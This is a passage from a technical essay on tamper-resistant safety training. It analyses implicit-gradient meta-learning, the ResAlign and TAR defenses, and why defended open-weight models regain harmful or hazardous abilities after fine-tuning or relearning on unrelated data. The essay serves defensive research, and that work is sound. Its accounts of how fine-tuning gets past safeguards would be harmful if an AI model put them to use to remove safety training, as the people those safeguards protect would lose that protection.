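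A defender therefore has two possible sources of resistance. The first is that real attacks stop after finitely many steps. On a strongly convex loss, the defender can only delay the attacker, and the delay grows slowly with the starting distance from the minimum. With a curvature of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, starting ten times as far away adds only about 230 steps. The second is a non-convex loss, where a different start can lead the attacker into a worse valley or onto a long plateau. Implicit differentiation does not help find such a start. If each valley has a single lowest point, every start within a valley leads to the same endpoint, and the endpoint jumps only at the valley's edge. Its gradient with respect to the start is therefore zero almost everywhere.

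*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) explicitly aims to delay relearning, using a measure of how long gradient descent takes to relearn the removed material. The delay depended on the attacker's optimizer. When the attacker used Adam, the image model's outputs closely resembled the original Stable Diffusion model's, and the method was about as vulnerable as earlier ones.

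### Tying the attack to its start

Rajeswaran and colleagues restore the dependence on θ by changing the inner problem. Their method, iMAML, adds a penalty for moving away from the starting weights:

φ = the minimizer over φ′ of L_att(φ′) + (ρ/2)‖φ′ − θ‖².

The condition at the minimum is now ∇L_att(φ) + ρ(φ − θ) = 0, which does contain θ. Differentiating it gives (H + ρI) dφ/dθ = ρI, so the attack Jacobian is (I + H/ρ)⁻¹. The meta-gradient g is the solution of

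(I + H/ρ) g = ∇L_def(φ).

Implicit differentiation replaces the long product of matrices with a single linear system that uses the curvature only at the minimum. The defender can therefore discard the attack's intermediate weights, and the attack can use any optimizer that reaches the minimum.

An edit to θ is multiplied by ρ/(ρ + c) along a direction with curvature c. The next table compares the resulting estimates with the exact meta-gradient, (0.000001, 0.818, 2.653), of the plain 20-step attack in the three-direction example.

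| Penalty (ρ) | Estimate | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.667, 0.990, 1.053) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 1 | (0.167, 0.909, 2.000) | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | (0.107, 0.857, 6.000) | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | no solution | – | – |
| 0.4 | (0.074, 0.800, −4.000) | 2.40 | −0.88 |

At ρ = 1, the estimate points in almost exactly the right direction. At ρ = 0.5, the penalty exactly cancels the ridge's curvature of −0.5, so the system is singular in the third direction. Below 0.5, the equation has a solution, but it describes a point balanced on top of the ridge, which an attacker would move away from, so the estimate has the wrong sign in the direction that matters most. To avoid this, ρ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature.

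A defender can try to choose ρ to match a particular attack. For weak curvature, K steps of gradient descent multiply an edit by about 1 − ηKc, while the penalized attack multiplies it by about 1 − c/ρ, so the two match when ρ = 1/(ηK). In the example, this gives 0.5, which is the singular value of ρ. For a 64-step attack it gives 0.16, where the ridge component has the wrong sign. The matching rule fails once an attack magnifies edits along some ridge by a factor of about e (2.7).

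### Solving the linear system

Inverting I + H/ρ directly is impossible for a large model, but two standard methods need only Hessian-vector products. The first is the Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − …:

g = v − (H/ρ)v + (H/ρ)²v − …,

where v is ∇L_def(φ). The first term alone is the first-order estimate at φ. The series converges only if every curvature is smaller in size than ρ. In the example with ρ = 1, the steep direction has curvature 5, and the first five terms add up to 521 instead of 0.167. The sum's cosine with the exact meta-gradient is 0.004. Taking smaller steps toward the solution fixes this. With a step of 0.3, five iterations give a cosine of 0.94.

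This method is closely related to backward truncation. Vicol and colleagues review a result that K terms of a Neumann series give the same answer as differentiating through K training steps that start at the optimum. Backward truncation gives a gradient of zero for a plain fine-tuning attack, but the penalty makes every step depend on θ directly, including the last few. The exponential error bound of Shaban and colleagues can therefore apply if the penalized loss is strongly convex.

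The second method, conjugate gradients, finds the solution by minimizing the quadratic ½wᵀ(I + H/ρ)w − wᵀv. It picks each search direction so that later steps don't undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it needs at most one step per distinct curvature, so it solves the example in three steps. The quadratic must have a unique minimum, so ρ must again be larger than the magnitude of any negative curvature.

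Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the accuracy of iMAML's gradient on a linear regression problem where they could calculate the true gradient. Two conjugate-gradient steps left a small error, and five removed it. In an image-recognition task, full backpropagation filled a 12 GB GPU after about 16 inner steps, while iMAML's memory use didn't grow with the number of steps. Their theorem bounds the error from solving the inner problem only approximately, but it assumes that the penalized loss is strongly convex.

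iMAML's few-shot results are less favorable to the first-order estimate than the MiniImagenet comparison by Finn and colleagues. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, first-order MAML reached 89.4% accuracy with twenty classes and one example per class, compared with 95.8% for exact MAML and 94.5% for iMAML. With a stronger inner optimizer, iMAML reached 96.2%. On MiniImagenet, iMAML's small lead was within the margins of error.

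For tamper resistance, the penalty introduces its own bias. The gradient is exact for an attacker who stays near θ and converges, but a real attacker doesn't have to do either. In the example with ρ = 1, the penalized factor on the ridge stays at 2 no matter how long the real attack runs, while the true factor reaches 23 after 64 steps. Lowering ρ to allow a more distant attack brings back the original problem. For a convex loss, as *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) notes, the lowest penalized loss approaches the ordinary minimum as the penalty vanishes, and that minimum is the same from every start.

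### ResAlign

*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses this gradient in ResAlign, a defense for text-to-image models whose developer has removed their ability to produce sexual images. The main concern is that ordinary users undo the removal by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless pictures can restore much of the ability.

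ResAlign adds a penalty for the rise in its harmful-content loss from θ to the fine-tuned weights. That loss is low when the model reconstructs harmful images poorly. To differentiate the fine-tuned term, Li and colleagues treat the fine-tuned weights as the minimizer of the penalized problem above, whose minimum value as a function of θ is called the Moreau envelope. They set ρ to 1 and run five iterations of the Neumann series.

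Unlike iMAML, ResAlign doesn't include the penalty in the simulated fine-tuning. It runs 5 to 30 ordinary steps and then applies the formula as if the result were the penalized minimum. With plain gradient descent at the largest learning rate in the simulations, 0.0001, 30 steps move the weights by only about 0.003 times the gradient. At ρ = 1, the penalty's gradient would then cancel only about 0.3% of the loss gradient, whereas at the penalized minimum it would cancel all of it. The true Jacobian is about I − 0.003H, but the series begins I − H, so it overstates the curvature correction by a factor of more than 300. Adam's rescaling can make its steps much larger relative to the gradient, so ρ = 1 may be a better fit for the simulations that use Adam.

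Li and colleagues compared estimators, which few developers of these defenses have done. In early trials, they ran a nudity detector on test images after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, a set of user-generated pictures. The detector flagged 16% of the images with the first-order estimate and 7% with the implicit one. Training took about 50 minutes with the first-order estimate and about 58 with the implicit one. Full backpropagation was impractical because a single A100 GPU could unroll only three steps.

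This is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of estimator can affect resistance, but it doesn't show that the better result came from a more accurate gradient. Li and colleagues don't report gradient errors, and the implicit estimate may have helped by penalizing curvature more heavily than the exact gradient would. They could have checked the estimates' accuracy on three-step simulations, where they had enough memory to compute the exact gradient and measure its cosine similarity with each estimate.

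Their theoretical explanation doesn't settle this either. They show that ResAlign's extra term approximately penalizes the total curvature of the harmful-content loss if fine-tuning shifts the weights by a small random amount. But if that shift doesn't depend on θ, the attack's Jacobian is the identity and the first-order estimate is exact. The argument therefore supports training at shifted weights but gives no reason to prefer the implicit gradient over the first-order estimate.

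An ablation suggests that attack mismatch mattered more than the gradient. Li and colleagues added ResAlign's components one at a time and fine-tuned each resulting model on DreamBench++, another set of harmless images.

| Version | Flagged images after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No simulated fine-tuning | 22.7% |
| Implicit gradient, fixed simulation | 18.3% |
| Varied training data added | 3.2% |
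| Varied fine-tuning settings added | 1.9% |

Varying the simulated data brought the largest drop. The table doesn't include a first-order version with the same variety, so the implicit gradient may have contributed more once the simulations were diverse. ResAlign also beat Zheng and Yeh's first-order method IMMA, with 6.9% of images flagged on DiffusionDB against 13.2%. But IMMA used a fixed simulation, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the implicit gradient from that of varied simulations either.

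Larger values of 1/ρ made training less stable. Li and colleagues attribute this to greater variance in the gradient estimate. The instability also fits the convergence condition for the Neumann series, since a smaller ρ leaves more curvatures too large for the series to converge.

Li and colleagues tested the assumption that the attacker stays near θ by rewarding it for moving away. On harmless data, the results were close to those of normal fine-tuning, with about 5% of images flagged on DiffusionDB. But the test was mild, because at their default settings Adam moves each weight by roughly 0.00001 a step, or 0.002 over the whole 200-step attack. When the same attacker trained on sexually explicit images, the detector flagged 24%, compared with 36% for the original model. They accept that harmfulness rises when all the fine-tuning data are toxic, which is the case closest to a deliberate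 attack.

### Where the inner problem suits the theorem

Implicit gradients are better justified in defenses whose simulated attacker optimizes something other than the model's weights. The attacker's loss then depends directly on the defended weights, so the attack's endpoint depends on them even after convergence.

In *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, Di, Yu and colleagues (2024) train a model to forget particular examples. Their simulated opponent, an auditor, trains a small classifier to tell the forgotten examples from unseen ones using only the model's outputs. When the classifier is a linear support vector machine, the auditor's problem is convex and its optimality conditions fully describe the solution. The defender differentiates through these conditions with existing optimization software. The auditor never changes the model, so success against it is not evidence of resistance to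 fine-tuning.

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for removing backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make an image classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. The inner problem is to find the single pattern of limited size that causes the most errors when added to every image. The defender then updates the classifier with an implicit gradient, which accounts for how the worst pattern changes with the weights.

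The derivation of that correction assumes that the pattern is a stationary point, where the loss has zero gradient with respect to the pattern. The correction is proportional to this gradient, so it is zero whenever that assumption holds. Zeng and colleagues apply it to imperfect patterns, arguing that second-order methods tolerate inaccurate curvature. Their method worked with only 100 clean images and ran over 13 times faster than the fastest baseline when the backdoor targeted one class. Ordinary adversarial training gave erratic results across 20 runs, but it also searched for the pattern differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit gradient.

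### Prospects for language models

It is unclear whether anyone has used an implicit gradient to protect a language model from harmful fine-tuning. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) comes close by treating unlearning as a game against an attacker who relearns the removed material, but it uses sharpness-aware minimization, which trains against the worst small change to the weights and doesn't require a converged attack. *MoreauPruner* (2024) applies the gradient of a Moreau envelope to language models, but uses it to decide which weights to prune.

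Memory wouldn't rule the method out. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per number, conjugate gradients require four working vectors, or 64 GB, plus 32 GB for the original and attacked weights. Activations would add to this, as would higher precision if the solver needs it, but the total doesn't depend on the length of the attack. Five Hessian-vector products would also add little computation to a 64-step simulation.

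Negative curvature is a more serious obstacle. ρ has to exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature at the attacked weights, which Granziol and Juarev's estimates suggest could be very large. As ρ grows, I + H/ρ approaches the identity, so the implicit gradient approaches the first-order estimate it was meant to improve on.

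## Whether gradient error explains why defended models fail

PATCHER's developers argue in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* that conventional adversarial training gives poor robustness because its estimated gradient deviates from the true one. By the true gradient they mean the gradient for the real attack, so their explanation combines estimator error with attack mismatch. A narrower claim blames estimator error alone: the defender differentiated the simulated attack inaccurately, and the defended model failed for that reason. This claim needs four premises:

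1. The defense relied on an estimated meta-gradient.
2. The estimate was far from the exact meta-gradient during training.
3. Because of that error, training reached weights that resist the simulated attack less well, or at a higher cost in capability, than the exact gradient would have found.
4. The better weights would also have resisted the real attack.

### Failure without a meta-gradient

Zloczower and colleagues tested how well six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, a sharpness-aware unlearning method, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) hold up when an attacker keeps training. They applied each defense to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the defended models and undefended copies for three epochs on 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates. At 21 checkpoints in each run, they measured general capability and harmfulness, the latter with StrongREJECT,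 an automated judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request.

All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. The score rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 barely counts as a failure, so the final scores are more informative than the number of runs in which the score rose. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

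The exceptions included Zephyr-7B defended with VAA, whose harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But that defended model was already weak, with a capability of 0.425 at release compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. In some other runs, the attack increased harmfulness but reduced capability. At the highest learning rate, Qwen3-8B defended with VAA ended at a harmfulness of 0.241, while its capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Each run used a single seed, and all runs used the same harmful dataset.

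Only Booster and CTRAP estimate a gradient through a simulated attack, and both simulate one step. VAA's training includes a harmful fine-tuning run, but only to identify the safety examples the model tends to forget. SDD is the clearest counterexample to the first premise. It uses ordinary fine-tuning to train the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent, unrelated text. Its gradient therefore has no bias from omitting an attack Jacobian, but its protection still eroded.

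Gradient error is also unlikely to explain why Booster's defense erodes, because Booster's gradient estimate is nearly exact when the simulated step is short enough. The more likely problem is that simulating one step gives little information about an attack of 3,375 steps.

These results show that estimator bias isn't the only reason defenses fail. They don't show how much it matters in TAR or MLAC, which Zloczower and colleagues didn't run. Bias should matter most in those defenses because they simulate many steps. The study also can't show whether defenses with a simulated attack do better or worse than the rest, because Zloczower and colleagues didn't select the models in the same way. They took the last checkpoint of the training run for Booster and CTRAP, but for the other four defenses they chose settings that balanced harmfulness and capability on validation data.

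### Whether training solved its own problem

There is little direct evidence for the second premise, because published bounds on the error are loose and measurements on language models are lacking. The third premise is easier to check. Training with an inaccurate gradient estimate can still lower the defense loss if the estimate points downhill and the steps are small. A defender can test whether it did by repeating the simulated attack on the finished model and measuring the defense loss. A high loss would be consistent with a bad estimator, though noise or a conflict with the capability term could also cause it. A low loss would mean that training achieved its objective, and that gradient error probably didn't cause any later failure.

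TAR passes this check, since its entropy loss ended up low along the whole 64-step simulated attack. For the version that protects refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues found that by the end of training, the attacked model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer close to 100% of the time throughout the simulated attack. Yet jailbreak prompts still succeeded most of the time after real fine-tuning attacks. Even before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model. The first-order gradient was good enough to bring the training loss down, but the low loss didn't carry over to a test with different fine-tuning data and jailbreak prompts.

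Estimator error could still have caused harm that this check misses. Many settings of the weights may resist the same simulated attack, and a biased gradient may lead training to one that loses more capability. TAR's biosecurity model lost 12.6 points of ordinary accuracy. An exact gradient might have achieved the same resistance with a smaller loss, so a fair comparison of estimators has to hold ordinary accuracy equal.

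### The same weights, different outcomes

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested the version of TAR's biosecurity model that was retrained on clean data, and RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise without simulating an attack.

Researchers later repeated three of the original attacks on TAR with the original code, running each five times with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported hazardous-knowledge accuracy near chance after two of the attacks and about 45% after the third. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the most successful run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the undefended model. RepNoise was also unpredictable. At two of the three learning rates tested, the worst of five runs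 left it almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defense. Small changes to the training software or settings also changed the results, in some cases making the attacks succeed consistently.

Estimator bias can't explain the differences between repeated runs. All five runs of an attack on TAR started from the same released weights, so they shared whatever gradient error had shaped those weights. Bias could have made the weights fragile in general, but RepNoise, which doesn't use a meta-gradient, was fragile too.

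These results led Tamirisa and colleagues to find the seed fault and correct their experiments. Qi and colleagues describe the original claim as resistance for up to 5,000 steps, whereas the revised TAR paper claims resistance for hundreds of steps. The revised claim is compatible with failures at 1,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues also found extremely large gradients in the first few steps of some attacks on TAR. They suspect that these gradients cause large, damaging changes to the weights, and that TAR's effect may depend on this instability. If so, a more accurate meta-gradient wouldn't necessarily have helped. Destabilizing the simulated attacker's training satisfies the defense loss just as well as removing the knowledge, and an exact gradient would follow whichever lowered the loss fastest.

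### Rival explanations

A simulated attack that is too short and a bad gradient can both end in a model that fails, but the failure should come at different times. If length is the problem, the model should survive an attack of the simulated length and fail later, and a longer simulation should postpone the failure. If the estimator is the problem, the model should already do badly at the simulated length, and a longer simulation might worsen the failure because the first-order error usually grows with the number of steps. MLAC, TAR and PATCHER all became more resistant with longer simulations, which favors length as the explanation. But TAR held for about 500 steps after simulating 64, which neither explanation accounts for.

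The simulated attacks may also be too much alike. Hu, Shen and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) that a defender can't anticipate unknown attacks, and that defenses built on simulation get much worse when the attacker changes strategy or uses more harmful data. Their alternative gives less weight to suspicious examples during fine-tuning, so it works only for a provider that controls the training. Training on a narrow set of simulated attacks should leave a model strong against similar attacks and weak against others, while estimator error should weaken it against both. TAR fits the first pattern, since adding one new kind of simulated attacker, with no change to the estimator, cut accuracy after that kind of attack by about half.

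A poor defense loss can be low even when the attacked model still behaves harmfully. To detect this, the defender has to measure the loss and the harmful behavior at the same attacked weights. If the loss is low but the behavior is still harmful, a more accurate gradient of the same loss won't help. TAR's refusal results suggest this mismatch but don't establish it, because Tamirisa and colleagues measured the preference rate during simulated attacks and the jailbreak rate after different attacks.

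Random noise in training could also explain why defended models fail. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reports that the method is very sensitive to its random seed. With one seed the defense lasted three epochs of an attack, and with another it failed within one epoch at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with another defense, BECON. In one test, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise looked better with the first seed and worse with the other two.

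To help tell noise from bias, a defender could average each update over more batches and simulated attacks while keeping the estimator the same. If resistance then improved and became more consistent between seeds, noise was at least part of the problem.

### Knowledge left in the weights

A defense may also hide knowledge without removing it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text covering knowledge that TAR was meant to preserve, with no bioweapons material. The model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions largely returned. The text couldn't have taught it this knowledge, so much of it must have survived the defense. Without any fine-tuning, TAR's first release answered over 45% of the questions correctly when Qi and colleagues changed the prompt format and how they extracted its answers.

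Ordinary unlearning methods have the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with a method called RMU. An intervention that changed none of the model's weights restored its accuracy to 64.7%, about the same as the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested RMU, another existing method, and a new method it introduces, and none of the three withstood fine-tuning.

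One explanation, from *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), is that unlearning often adds a single mechanism that suppresses everything at once, so an attacker who relearns part of the material disables the mechanism and recovers the rest. The paper proposes unlearning in stages so that each stage creates a different mechanism, and this improved resistance to relearning.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data is the best way to detect hidden knowledge, because any knowledge that returns was still in the model. If the attacker has to supply the missing material, and the model learns it no faster than a model that never had it, the defense probably removed the knowledge.

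Hidden knowledge and gradient bias could both explain why defended models fail, since training with a biased gradient might hide knowledge that training with an exact one would erase. But the usual defense losses reward poor performance after the simulated attack, whether the knowledge has been erased or just hidden too well for that attack to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) avoids this problem by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so the model learns less of it.

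### When the exact gradient is worse

The fourth premise, that weights found with an exact gradient would resist the real attack, can fail even if the other three hold. The three-direction example shows how this can happen when the real attacker's data swap the curvatures of the first and third directions. The table gives each gradient's cosine similarity with the meta-gradient of each attack.

| Gradient that the defender follows | Simulated attack | Swapped attack |
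|---|---|---|
| Exact, simulated attack only | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| First-order | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Exact, averaged over both attacks | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The first-order estimate treats all directions equally, so it does moderately well against both attacks, while the exact gradient for one attack does badly against the other. If the defender simulates both attacks, the exact gradient is again slightly better than the first-order estimate. This is an extreme case, because the defense loss is linear and the two attackers are exact opposites. If the attackers resembled each other, the exact gradient would keep more of its advantage.

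*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Meta-Unlearning, a defense for image models that uses second-order gradients. It objects that Meta-Unlearning simulates specific attack patterns and that the resulting self-destruction doesn't distinguish malicious fine-tuning from legitimate use. The paper argues for a competing method, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the second-order terms.

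Other work has matched or beaten TAR without a more accurate meta-gradient. The cyber-defense survey reports that an unlearning method combined with sharpness-aware minimization matches TAR's robustness without meta-learning. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adding sharpness-aware minimization made all three unlearning methods tested more resistant to relearning. The match with TAR could mean that simulating a long attack adds little, or that it could add a lot if TAR's gradient were more accurate.

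Sondej and colleagues kept a first-order gradient in MUDMAN and still outperformed their adapted version of TAR by 40%. Most of the gain came from disruption masking, which doesn't restore the missing Jacobian. Errors in the gradient's length can't matter much in MUDMAN, because it rescales the gradient. So at least the adapted TAR could be improved a lot without a better gradient estimator.

### Testing the estimator alone

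The direct way to test whether gradient error explains these failures is to train the same language model twice, changing only the meta-gradient estimator, and compare how much harmful behavior an attack recovers from each model. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such test.

A few experiments come close to testing whether gradient error explains why defended models fail. In ResAlign's comparison, the implicit gradient did better than the first-order one, but the experiment used an image model and mostly harmless fine-tuning data. SEAM's test of finite-difference settings used a language model, but SEAM doesn't simulate an attack, so its gradient isn't a meta-gradient. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) concludes that simpler optimizers make ordinary unlearning more robust. This is a reason to doubt that more derivative information always helps, but the paper varies the optimizer used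 for unlearning, not the derivative of a simulated attack.

A proper test would need a model small enough to backpropagate through the entire simulated attack. The defender would train one version with the exact gradient and another with the approximation, keeping the loss, the simulated attacks and the number of updates the same, and compare them at equal accuracy on ordinary tasks. The defender would then attack each version with the simulated attack, a longer version of that attack and an unfamiliar one, to help separate estimator error from mismatch between simulated and real attacks. If the exact gradient improved resistance only to the simulated attack, estimator error would be real but would explain little about why defenses fail in practice.

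The test would also need enough repetitions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two estimators at the 5% significance level, it would need about 35 training runs per estimator if results varied between seeds as much as RepNoise's did in the comparison with BECON, where the standard deviation was about 15 points. It would need about three runs per estimator if the standard deviation were 1.7 points, as BECON's was in the same comparison.
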